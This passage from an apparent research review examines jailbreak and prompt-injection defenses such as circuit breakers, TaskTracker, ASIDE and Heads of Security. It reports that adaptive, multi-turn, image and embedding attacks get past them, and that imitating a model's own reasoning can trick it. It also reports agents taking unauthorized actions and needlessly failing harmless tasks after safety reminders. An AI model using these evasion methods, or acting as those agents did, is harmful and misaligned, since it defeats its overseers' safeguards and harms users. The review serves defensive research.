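The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so it doesn't show that RR is weaker than other defenses. Schwinn and Geisler consider this kind of access unrealistic for closed models and relevant mainly to open ones. The result also doesn't refute premise 3 for an attacker who can only type.

### What the embedding result implies for images

An embedding-space attack is also the extreme case of an image attack. In a model like LLaVA, someone who controls an image can put into the sequence only the vectors that the encoder and connector allow, while an embedding attacker can choose any vectors. If $I_m$ is the set of vector sequences that images can produce at $m$ positions, and $E_m$ is the set of all sequences of $m$ vectors, then

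$$I_m \subseteq E_m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best image}} \le \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best embedding}}.$$

The success rate of the best embedding attack on RR is an upper bound on the success rate of any image that fills the same number of positions. If that rate had been 9.6%, no such image could have done better. With a rate of 100%, the bound allows images any success rate from 0% to 100%. The bound doesn't apply to Flamingo-style models, where image content enters through extra layers.

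No one seems to have published a rerun of Zou and colleagues' image test with an attack adapted to RR. The closest experiment is in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* by Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024). They trained circuit breakers on text alone and then attacked the model through images, a comparison that Zou and colleagues did not make. The model, Meta's Chameleon-7B, converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary and processes them as it does words. The attackers had the model's weights and tried 80 harmful requests.

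| Attack | Original model | With circuit breakers trained on text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| A separate image for each request | 70.0–71.3% | 0.0–3.8% |
| One image for all requests | up to 72.5% | up to 10.0% |
| Optimized text for each request (GCG) | 63.8% | 10.0% |

On the original model, the image attacks worked better than the text attacks and took about a third as much computation to optimize, but with circuit breakers they worked no better than the text attacks. This is the best direct evidence that circuit breakers can extend protection from text to images. By contrast, CARE let through nearly half of the optimized images when it used only its text directions.

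Chameleon's design may have helped. It matches each part of an image to one of a fixed set of tokens, so small changes to pixels often have no effect. Rando and colleagues got around this during optimization by using a continuous approximation of the matching step, and the rates in the table depend on that approximation. When they restored the real tokenizer on the undefended model, the success rate fell from 70.0% to zero for images from one version of the attack and from 71.3% to 47.5% for images from the other. An attacker who can set vectors freely therefore has a large advantage over one who has to supply a real image. LLaVA has no such matching step, so an attacker has finer control through its images.

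Rando and colleagues also did not adapt their attack to the defense. They optimized images against the protected model, but still aimed to make it begin its answer by agreeing, as attacks on unprotected models do. Schwinn and Geisler's work shows how misleading a low success rate from such a test can be. The circuit breakers also often made Chameleon produce gibberish. Under the separate-image attacks, about a third of its answers were neither refusals nor successful jailbreaks.

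*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) adapted image-based attacks to a range of defenses, which it does not describe as representation-level. Against one of them, SnapGuard, the attack success rate on one type of agent rose from 15.9% to 80.6%. RR's low attack success rates on images were measured with attacks designed for other models, so we won't know how well it resists adapted attacks until someone runs a similar test on it.

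### Experts with a chat window

A chat conversation is a more realistic test of text because it requires only an ordinary user's access. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. Up to three testers tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each tester had up to 30 minutes per request and no limit on messages. An attack counted only if the tester, a second person and GPT-4o all judged it successful.

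The researchers also ran six automated attacks, each limited to a single message. The table compares the results. DERTA trains a model to refuse at any point in an answer, without targeting the model's internal vectors.

| Defense | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
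| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0% (reported by Zou and colleagues) | – | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

The combined rate for the six automated attacks is the fairer one to compare with the human rate, since several people could also work on the same request. Li and colleagues still warn that the two columns are not like for like. Two of the automated attacks used the model's weights, which the testers did not have, but none could continue over several turns of conversation. Human testing also costs orders of magnitude more. For Cygnet, the researchers took the automated figure from the original paper, which may have used a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

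A low score on automated attacks poorly predicted how a defense would fare against people. Cygnet had blocked every automated text-based attack, yet the testers broke it more often than they broke RR. Nearly 92% of the testers' successes took more than one turn. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn attacks, so the RR result is consistent with those claims and shows a gap they had acknowledged.

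Li and colleagues did not have the testers attack the original Llama-3-8B, so their results can't show how much the defenses helped. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, using Crescendo, an automated attack that approaches a harmful subject gradually. They allowed up to ten turns and ten retries per attempt and planned 20 attempts on each of ten requests. The attack succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% with RR.

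Both rates are far above RR's 3.8% average on single-turn attacks, and they are close enough to each other that RR may have given little protection. Judging from the percentages, the researchers scored about 173 attempts on the original model and 153 on RR, so a ten-point difference could be due to chance. The effect also varied by request. The rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for one weapons request but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for another.

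### Thousands of random variations

Attackers can also defeat RR within a single turn if they can retry often enough. Hughes and colleagues applied their random changes to requests sent to the RR version of Llama-3-8B and, with up to 10,000 attempts per request, got harmful answers to 52% of 159 requests. They needed neither the weights nor output probabilities. The rate was 94% against Llama 3.1 8B without RR, but that model is slightly newer than the one RR was applied to, so the gap doesn't exactly measure RR's benefit. Cygnet's rate was 67%, after the researchers also tuned its system prompt.

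They modeled the success rate after $N$ attempts as

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = a N^{-b}.$$

Under this formula, each tenfold increase in the number of attempts multiplies $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ by the same factor. If an attack succeeds on 10% of requests after ten attempts and on 30% after 100, the formula predicts 53% after 1,000 and 72% after 10,000. The attacker can succeed more often just by repeating the same method, so to withstand many attempts, a defender would have to make each one far less likely to succeed.

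The researchers saw similar curves for images and audio. After 7,200 attempts, success rates ranged from 25% to 88% across six models that accept images and from 59% to 87% across four that accept audio. None of these models had RR, so the results don't show whether retrying through a second channel would help an attacker defeat RR. In the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, Hughes and colleagues also report that the attack works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

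RR did change which requests were hard. Rankings of the requests by the number of attempts needed were similar for most pairs of models, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, but the correlations between RR and the other models were only 0.3 to 0.5. RR therefore seems to protect differently from ordinary refusal training, which fits its design, but random changes could still get past it.

### Attacks adapted to each defense

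The strongest test of RR through text comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defenses and adapted the attack to each. Against circuit breakers, they gave an attacker model without safety training the methods section of the RR paper and trained it on the results of its attempts. The attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts for each request and used the defended model's output probabilities but not its weights. Its success rate on HarmBench was 100%, and the researchers checked the successes by hand.

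Nasr and colleagues group RR with defenses that train on existing attacks, and say it failed because training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize. That explanation doesn't quite fit RR, whose training data contained harmful requests and answers but none of the attacks used to test it. The broader point still applies, since RR learned from a finite set of states and the attacker searched for others.

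In their view, adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when the perturbations were optimized during training, and only against the kinds of attack used in that training. LAT optimizes its perturbations during training but was not among the twelve defenses. The 75.4% success rate of Li and colleagues' testers suggests that LAT's perturbations did not cover what happens in a long conversation.

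Ten of the twelve defenses were meant to stop prompt injection. The researchers tested most of these on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks and reads planted text in a tool's output. They chose 80 scenarios and allowed an automated search up to 800 attempts on each. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The fixed attack is the benchmark's standard injection. The attempt counts cover only scenarios where the search succeeded.

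| Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

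Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the wording or layout of the prompt, MELON runs the agent twice and compares its actions, and the others are separate classifiers. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack, with adaptive attacks succeeding between 47% and 81% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 5% under the fixed attack to 96% under the adaptive one.

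The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Together, the contestants had many more independent tries than the search, so this doesn't show that a typical person does better than the search. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

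None of these injection defenses works on internal vectors, so their failure is only weak evidence about representation-level defenses. But the gap between the fixed and adaptive columns is a reason for caution about any defense tested only on a fixed collection of attacks, including HiddenDetect and both systems called OmniGuard. Detectors that read internal vectors can have the same problem. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) tested JBShield, which checks a model's internal states for harmful and jailbreak-related concepts. The ordinary GCG attack did not get past it, but an attack aimed directly at those two concepts could.

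### Harmful answers in states that look harmless

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied why gradual conversations get past the RR model. They took a harmful answer from each of five such conversations and gave it to the model again, varying only how much of the earlier conversation came before it. They used a classifier trained on RR's own training examples to label the model's vector at each word of the answer as harmful or ordinary. The classifier was 99.9% accurate on new single-turn examples of the same kind.

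As they restored earlier turns, the classifier labeled fewer of the answer's vectors as harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first restored turn. With the whole conversation restored, the vectors were closer to RR's harmless examples than to its harmful ones. Replacing the conversation with a direct request for the same content raised the share labeled harmful again. The answer's wording stayed the same throughout, so the change must have come from the context.

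This is possible because attention makes a word's vector depend on the preceding conversation. Suppose a defense reacts when the first number in a vector exceeds 2, and a harmful answer to a direct request produces (3, 0). If a harmless-looking conversation adds (−2, 2), the vector becomes (1, 2) and the defense does nothing, although the model is writing the same answer. RR's retain loss makes this worse by training the model to leave vectors from ordinary conversations unchanged.

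This contradicts Zou and colleagues' claim that the representation behind a harmful output is independent of the attack. The same output can have different representations, and attackers can influence the representation through the context. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the earlier conversation into a single user message, the results were almost the same, so the effect came from the content of the context rather than the labels marking who wrote it.

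The evidence is limited to five conversations and one type of attack. The classifier may also respond to some other difference between long conversations and RR's short examples. Either way, the model's states in these conversations were unlike the harmful states RR had trained on.

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) found another way for harmful content to bypass a safeguard. He traced how a signal about sensitive content leads to refusal in three small models (Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B). An attention component in a middle layer, which he calls a gate, responds to the signal first, and components in later layers then strengthen the push toward refusal. The gate contributes little to the output directly, but switching it off weakened most of the later components he tested.

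Frank then disguised the requests with a simple cipher. The signal fell by 66% in Qwen3-8B, 88% in Phi-4-mini and 70% in Gemma-2-2B, and the gates had much less effect. In Phi-4-mini, a related signal appeared in layers 24 to 29, well after the gate at layer 13, so the model may have decoded the request's meaning too late for the gate to respond. When he copied the gate's activity from the plain version of the request into the disguised one, Phi-4-mini's refusals rose from 0 to 58 out of 120, by an automated check's count.

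The models mostly treated the disguised requests as puzzles, so Frank's experiment doesn't show that the cipher produced harmful answers. It also didn't include circuit breakers, and the Qwen3-8B part concerned political censorship rather than dangerous requests. It does show that a safeguard at one layer can miss content that becomes recognizable only at a later layer. RR interrupts answers as well as requests, so it has more chances to respond than a single gate, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found harmless-looking states during the answers too.

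These studies are stronger evidence against premise 3 than against premise 2. RR did not cover every harmful state that typed text can reach. Harmful answers in long conversations might still have a recognizable pattern that was missing from RR's short examples. A defender could look for that pattern by training on conversations, but Google's experience with its probes suggests this would be difficult, because catching more multi-turn attacks came with many more false alarms.

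### Whether the defenses still raise the cost

Defenders can reply that these defenses are useful even if experts can defeat them. Before the defenses, many requests succeeded with a ready-made jailbreak or a forced opening. Afterwards, attackers needed expertise, thousands of attempts or a specially trained attacker model. Hughes and colleagues' comparison of 52% with 94% supports this, even allowing for the different versions of Llama.

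RR has also held up in a different task. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A fixed change to the internal vectors recovered 99% of the hidden ability without RR but none of it with RR. Even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% with RR. Embedding-space attacks designed for each input are stronger than these methods and, as the paper acknowledges, can defeat circuit breakers.

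Li and colleagues' testers gave mixed accounts of how much harder the defenses made their attacks. One estimated that Cygnet added 10 to 15 minutes per success, while another found LAT only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3. The average times in the table are all under 18 minutes, but they exclude failed attempts and have no undefended model for comparison. Someone who wants an answer to one dangerous question can also spend far longer on it than a tester with 240 requests to cover. One tester also reported that RR could lapse into gibberish on a harmless question about what doctors do, once the answer mentioned disease.

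How much the extra effort matters depends on what else protects the system. A company that runs its own model can limit attempts and suspend accounts, which makes 10,000 tries on one request impractical. It can also withhold the output probabilities that Nasr and colleagues' attack used. Someone who has downloaded an open model faces none of these limits. Nasr and colleagues add that a defense is not secure in the way encryption is if an attacker can defeat it with a day on a group of graphics processors. They did not try to measure how hard each defense was to break. Their 100% success rate therefore shows that RR can fail on any of the requests they tried, but not how much effort a typical attacker would need.

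The reply therefore makes a convincing case for using circuit breakers alongside other safeguards. But it doesn't support the shared-representation argument, which needs a defense to cover all harmful states, not just make them harder to reach.

### What failures on one channel say about adding more

In every attack on RR, LAT and Cygnet described here, the attackers either had only one channel or set the input vectors directly. The claim that added channels add no risk relied on the defenses having full coverage, and these results show that they don't. The results can't show that added channels make a model less safe, because none of these experiments compared the same defended model with and without a second channel open.

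The effect of a new channel would depend on the attacker. Anyone who can repeat Nasr and colleagues' attack already succeeds on every request through text, so adding images could not raise their success rate. Li and colleagues' testers succeeded on 51.7% of requests to RR. Sending images as well might have raised that rate by anywhere from 0 to 48.3 percentage points, depending on how many of the remaining requests the images worked on.

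Less skilled attackers may gain the most from an image channel. Suppose RR raises the number of attempts a typical request needs from ten to 5,000 when it is typed, but only from ten to 50 when it is sent as a photo. An attacker with enough patience succeeds either way, so a test that allows many attempts would show no added risk from images. An attacker who gives up after 100 attempts would usually fail without the image channel and succeed with it.

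## Tool results, documents and memory

Emails, web pages and saved notes usually reach the model as text, like typed questions. If shared representations were enough to protect a channel, these channels would be the easiest to protect.

Safety defenses inside a model probably do make its robustness independent of the number of input channels when the content is inherently harmful, such as instructions for building a weapon, because they can recognize that content without identifying its source. But an instruction like "forward this email" is harmless when it comes from the user and an attack when it comes from a web page, so the defense has to identify who gave it.

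Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, make the same distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections. They argue that a model malfunctions whenever it follows an instruction found in outside data, even if the instruction is harmless. They compare this to a rule in some operating systems that a region of memory may be writable or executable, but never both.

### When sharing becomes a problem

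Let $h(a,s)$ be the internal state that results when instruction $a$ comes from source $s$. A representation-level defense decides whether to block a request by looking at that state. Suppose that

$$h(a,\text{user}) = h(a,\text{web page}).$$

The defense must then treat the two requests alike, so it either lets the attack through or refuses the user. To block only the attack, it needs internal states that differ by source. But on the stronger reading of premise 1, the same request produces similar states whichever channel it arrives through. That similarity helps a defense detect weapon instructions in every channel, but makes it harder to detect that an instruction is unauthorized.

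In practice, two internal states are almost never identical, because attention mixes in the surrounding text. A defense can rely on the difference only if it is large and consistent enough, and if an attacker can't erase it.

Circuit breakers do not address this problem. Zou and colleagues' function-call test did not include injected instructions. Representation rerouting might help if a web page told an agent to write malware, but if the page told it to forward an email, there would be no harmful state to reroute.

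### Whether models represent who is speaking

Software usually puts tags around each passage in a model's input to mark it as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these tags determine how a model represents the source. They put the same passages of web text inside five different tags and trained linear probes to identify each passage's tag from the model's vectors. Because only the tags differed, the probes could learn only their effect.

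The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. On average, the probes gave the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user tags, where the probes gave the same reasoning only a 2% probability of coming from the user. Writing style had the same effect on the vectors as a tag, and outweighed the tag when the two conflicted. In a similar test on several models, text that sounded like a user but was inside tool tags had only a 9% to 20% probability of being tool output.

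This confusion predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. Ye and colleagues also built an attack that imitates a model's reasoning. Without access to the weights and with only one attempt per request, it succeeded about 60% of the time across six OpenAI models. When they rephrased the forged reasoning to remove the model's style but keep the argument, the rate fell from 61% to 10%.

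The probes measure one linear pattern, mostly in the middle layers, so the model may also represent the source in some other way. In *ASIDE* (2025), Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate instructions from data in ordinary models after several layers, on prompts chosen to rule out simple word-level cues. These models therefore contain some information about the source. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that this information often has little influence on whose instructions the model follows, much as Qwen3-VL-8B could represent a danger in an image without refusing.

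*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that models that embed instructions and data in the same vector space can never prevent every injection. The proof has three parts: shared vectors do not reliably reveal where text came from, attention lets untrusted text influence the computations that control the model's behavior, and a finite training set cannot cover every way of expressing an instruction. The proof does not establish how often attacks succeed, and it does not apply to architectures that enforce a separation between instructions and data.

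### Detecting a change of task

A defender doesn't have to rely on the model to work out who is speaking, because the surrounding software already knows when outside text arrives. Abdelnabi and colleagues' detector, TaskTracker, uses this knowledge. It records the model's vector at the last token after the model reads the user's request, records it again after the model reads the request and the document together, and subtracts:

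$$\Delta = h(\text{request and document}) - h(\text{request}).$$

A linear classifier then uses $\Delta$ to predict whether the document introduced a new task. Suppose the state after the request alone is (4, 1). A harmless document might move it to (4.2, 1.1), a difference of (0.2, 0.1), while a document with a planted instruction moves it to (4.5, 3), a difference of (0.5, 2). If the user had asked for both tasks at the start, the first state would already reflect both, and the difference should be small. The classifier can therefore give different results for the same instruction depending on when it arrives.

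The researchers trained these classifiers on mostly harmless planted tasks, such as trivia questions, and also tested them on jailbreaks and malicious instructions. The AUROC was at least 0.99 on all six models. On a private collection of about 13,000 harder examples, with long documents, several languages and subtle wording, it was 0.934 before retraining and 0.989 after. A commercial text classifier trained on similar data scored 0.959.

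One test checked whether the detector merely reacts to questions. Some documents told the model to answer a question, while others contained the same question in their prose, followed by its answer. On a small Phi-3 model, the detector's AUROC was 0.577 at layer 7 and 0.997 at layer 23. The later layers evidently distinguish an instruction from a sentence that only resembles one.

Ordinary text full of instructions is harder for TaskTracker. The researchers had a model summarize 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations and used a second version of TaskTracker to measure a learned distance between the two states. The average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for documents with planted instructions. It fell to 0.54 when they used a strongly worded prompt to make the model ignore instructions in the conversation. The detector therefore responds to how the model treats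 the text, and false alarms may depend on how the developer words the prompt.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tried only two attacks aimed at TaskTracker itself, and neither worked. One described the new instruction as a step toward the user's task, and the other told the model to lie about having received it.

### TaskTracker against people who knew about it

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe a much harder test in *LLMail-Inject*. In a public contest, 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send an unauthorized message. To succeed, an email had to reach the assistant, get past any defenses and trigger exactly the right action. The organizers told participants how the defenses worked and which of these goals each submission had met, but did not show them the assistant's answers.

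The table's success rates come from a scenario in which GPT-4o-mini was the assistant and attackers had to steal a figure from another email. The number of attempts is an average over four scenarios and two assistants, and covers only teams that succeeded. For the last column, the organizers replayed 25,323 emails that had triggered the assistant's email tool in the first phase.

| Defense | Teams that succeeded | Failed attempts before first success | Attacks detected on replay |
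|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text in the prompt) | 52.9% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All of these together | 16.6% | – | – |

TaskTracker was harder to get past than the text classifier but easier than a language model that read the email and judged it. It had a near-perfect AUROC in the original tests, yet 44% of teams got past it. The number of attempts varied widely between teams, so the averages are only a rough guide to the effort required.

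Versions of TaskTracker that took their vectors from newer models detected 88% and 95% of the same replayed attacks. Those figures probably overstate the newer versions' robustness, because the attackers had not been trying to evade them. In a second phase with stronger defenses, no one defeated the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. The organizers had changed several defenses at once, so this result doesn't show how much TaskTracker contributed.

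The contest is also an imperfect test of defenses that read a model's own states. TaskTracker took its vectors from open models such as Phi-3, so when the assistant was GPT-4o-mini, TaskTracker was monitoring a different model from the one under attack, and an email could affect the two differently.

### What injection probes learn

TaskTracker compares two states from the same conversation. A simpler probe uses one state, taken just after the model receives a tool's output, to predict whether that output contains an injection. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) showed that such a probe can easily learn to detect something other than the injection.

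Kale and Vishwanath used data from AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. Standard evaluations compare the moment after an injection with other moments in attacked conversations. These moments also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has read. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on only seven numbers describing position and length. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the model or the words.

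They then built fairer comparisons. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also tested harmless instructions meant for a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. Standard probes flagged most examples of each kind. Adding clean twins and look-alikes to the training data greatly reduced the false alarms.

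The table shows the median share of each kind of text that the probes flagged on six open models. "New applications" are ones the probes were not trained on, such as a travel-booking service after training on banking and Slack.

| Text in the tool's output | Familiar applications, standard training | Familiar applications, better training | New applications, standard training | New applications, better training |
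|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection (clean twin) | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without special formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In new applications, the improved probe kept its low false-alarm rate but missed 42% of the unformatted attacks. This was partly because all scores were lower there, so fewer attacks reached the threshold. With a threshold based on normal traffic from the training applications, the improved probe caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 95% in familiar applications. The protection transferred only partly, even though these channels all carry text to the same model.

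A simple classifier using only the words in the tool's output distinguished AgentDojo's attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the probe did. The probe's main advantage was that its threshold carried over to new applications. With thresholds from the training applications, the word classifier caught only 38% of successful attacks in new ones.

Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who try to fool the probe. They also point out that AgentDojo reuses the same attacker account within each application, so a probe could detect some attacks by recognizing an account number or email address.

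### Giving data different vectors

Detectors leave the model's representations as they are. Zverev and colleagues changed them so that the source of each token is explicit from the first layer. In their method, ASIDE, the software labels every token as instruction or data. Instructions keep their usual vectors. For data, the model takes the numbers in each vector two at a time and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

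$$(a,b) \mapsto (-b,a).$$

If the word "forward" has the vector (3, 1) in the user's request, it has the vector (−1, 3) in an email. The two vectors have the same length but are perpendicular. The developer then fine-tunes the model on ordinary instructions and data so it learns to use both forms. An attacker can choose the words in an email but not the label, so imitating a user's style can't undo the rotation.

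ASIDE in effect weakens premise 1 by design. It protects the model by making two text channels share less, while the model can still understand both.

The researchers trained six models without attack examples and compared them with ordinary models given marked data blocks and a prompt explaining them. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) on four sets of injections.

| Test | Ordinary model | ASIDE |
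|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45% | 36% |

Another experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers gave planted instructions the ordinary vectors instead of the rotated ones, the ASIDE model followed them almost twice as often. But making instruction and data tokens separable at the first layer is not enough. An earlier method called ISE also makes them perfectly separable there, by adding a learned offset to data vectors. In later layers the separation fell to about the level of an ordinary model, and on average ISE hardly reduced how often these injections succeeded.

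All of these tests used fixed attacks and a single exchange. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) later applied ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b and found that the resulting model had trouble using tools. It completed only 10% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks and almost none on three other benchmarks, so a low attack success rate would be weak evidence that it is robust.

### Controlling attention to untrusted text

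Shilov and colleagues propose a smaller change. Each layer of a transformer has several attention "heads", which gather information from earlier positions in parallel, and some heads matter more than others for following instructions. Their method, Heads of Security, learns how much each head should attend to untrusted text. If $s_j$ is a head's ordinary score for position $j$ and $\gamma_j$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the labels of the two positions involved, the head gives position $j$ the weight

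$$a_j = \frac{\gamma_j\,e^{s_j}}{\sum_k \gamma_k\,e^{s_k}}.$$

Suppose a head gives equal scores to the user's request and to an instruction planted in a web page, so each gets half of the head's attention. If the head has learned a value of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request's share rises to 91% and the planted instruction's falls to 9%. Other heads can still attend to the page normally, so the model can still summarize it. For Llama-3.3-70B, training sets only 46,080 of these values and leaves the model's 70 billion weights unchanged.

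The researchers tested the method with RL-Hammer, in which an attacker model learns by trial and error to rewrite injections, without needing access to the target's weights. They trained several attackers against different targets and tried each on every model. The table compares the highest attack success rate (ASR) with the rate for fixed attacks on the same benchmark. SecAlign is a defense that fine-tunes a model to ignore injections.

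| Model and defense | Fixed attacks | Strongest trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign | 0% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b with Heads of Security | 0% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign | 5% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with Heads of Security | 0% | 1% |

Fixed attacks showed no clear difference between an undefended gpt-oss-20b and the protected versions, but adaptive attacks showed a large one. The 10% estimate may be too low, because an attacker that almost never succeeds gets little feedback to learn from. The attacker trained directly against the protected gpt-oss-20b succeeded only 3.2% of the time during training, and ended up weaker against that model than an attacker trained against SecAlign.

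An attack that uses the weights avoids some of this problem. The researchers used another AI model to improve such an attack over 50 rounds, specifically against Heads of Security. On AgentDojo, it reached a 50% ASR after about 60 quadrillion arithmetic operations per example, compared with 22 to 23 quadrillion for the unprotected model and SecAlign. On a second benchmark, it needed 30 quadrillion instead of about nine. The defense roughly tripled the computation needed, but the attack still worked at least half the time. That counts against premise 3, at least for attackers who have the weights.

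*Semantic Overlays* (2026) also leaves the original weights alone, adding annotations that an operator can switch on or off for each request.

All these methods depend on correct labels, and labels do not always match what the user wants. If a user asks an assistant to follow the steps in a colleague's email, the user has authorized some of the email's instructions, even though the email is outside content. Shilov and colleagues limit their claim to outside content that is purely data, such as a page to summarize. The attention gates also do not address a harmful request that the user types, because its tokens carry the trusted label. Circuit breakers and instruction-data separation therefore protect against different attacks, and a developer could use both.

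### Safety reminders for agents

Whether an action is authorized can depend on a company's rules as well as on who asked for it. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models as tool-using agents on 192 tasks in 42 fields, such as payroll and aviation. Each task had one version that offered an unauthorized action, such as an improper transfer of money, and another that replaced it with an authorized counterpart.

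The researchers paused each agent just before it acted and continued the run twice from the same point. In one run, a neutral message told the agent to review the remaining work. In the other, the message also told it to check safety and permissions. The design called for 12,288 such pairs, of which the researchers analyzed 12,148. They counted three outcomes:

- *Rescue:* the agent completed the legitimate task safely only after the safety message.
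- *Persistently unsafe:* the agent took the unauthorized action after both messages.
- *Collateral loss:* the agent completed a harmless task after the neutral message but not after the safety message.

| Model | Rescue | Persistently unsafe | Collateral loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.5% | 85.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.6% | 28.9% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.0% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
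| Gemma-3-12B | 19.3% | 11.5% | 10.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.1% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.3% | 7.5% | 13.1% |

The same message helped some agents, had almost no effect on Qwen3-14B, and made Mistral-Small-24B fail more harmless tasks than it made risky ones safe. A figure in the middle column can be low even if the message didn't work, because an agent that avoids the unauthorized action after the neutral message can't be counted as persistently unsafe. The rates also combine runs with a jailbreak prompt earlier in the conversation and runs with a harmless replacement, so they don't measure how much the jailbreak contributed.

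To find where the message took effect, Wang and colleagues copied the vector at the last position from the safety run into the neutral run, one layer at a time. The effect on the model's next-token scores was negligible until late in the network and peaked 96% to 98% of the way through in all eight models. Changes near the output affect the scores more directly, so the late peak alone doesn't show that those layers determine the model's behavior. But copying the late vector also changed the agent's next tool call to match the safety run, usually more often than copying a vector from halfway through the model did.

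The researchers then used the size of this effect to predict outcomes on tasks the predictor had not been trained on. The best AUROC for any model was 0.675 for rescues, 0.702 for persistently unsafe runs and 0.777 for collateral losses. Several models scored close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, though some had only a handful of cases. A single number is a crude summary of the change, and a probe trained on the full vector might predict better. As it stands, the measurement would be too unreliable for deciding which actions to block.

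### Planted memories

Stored memory can delay an attack's effect. A malicious web page might lead a model to save a note, which the software inserts weeks later into a conversation that doesn't contain the page. The main tests of TaskTracker, ASIDE and Heads of Security used documents, emails and tool results, not planted memories, so they don't show how well these defenses would handle such a note.

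TaskTracker's design suggests that it could have difficulty with a planted note that the software inserts before the user's request. TaskTracker looks for changes after the request, so the earlier note affects both of the states it compares, and subtracting one from the other may remove much of the evidence. A developer could take a snapshot before the note arrives, but there would be no user request yet to compare it with.

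In its usual setup, Heads of Security labels the model's own writing as trusted. A note the model wrote after reading a malicious page might therefore count as trusted too, unless the software recorded where the information came from. Labeling every memory as untrusted would be safer, but the model might then ignore standing instructions the user had asked it to remember, such as always answering in French.

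### What another text channel adds

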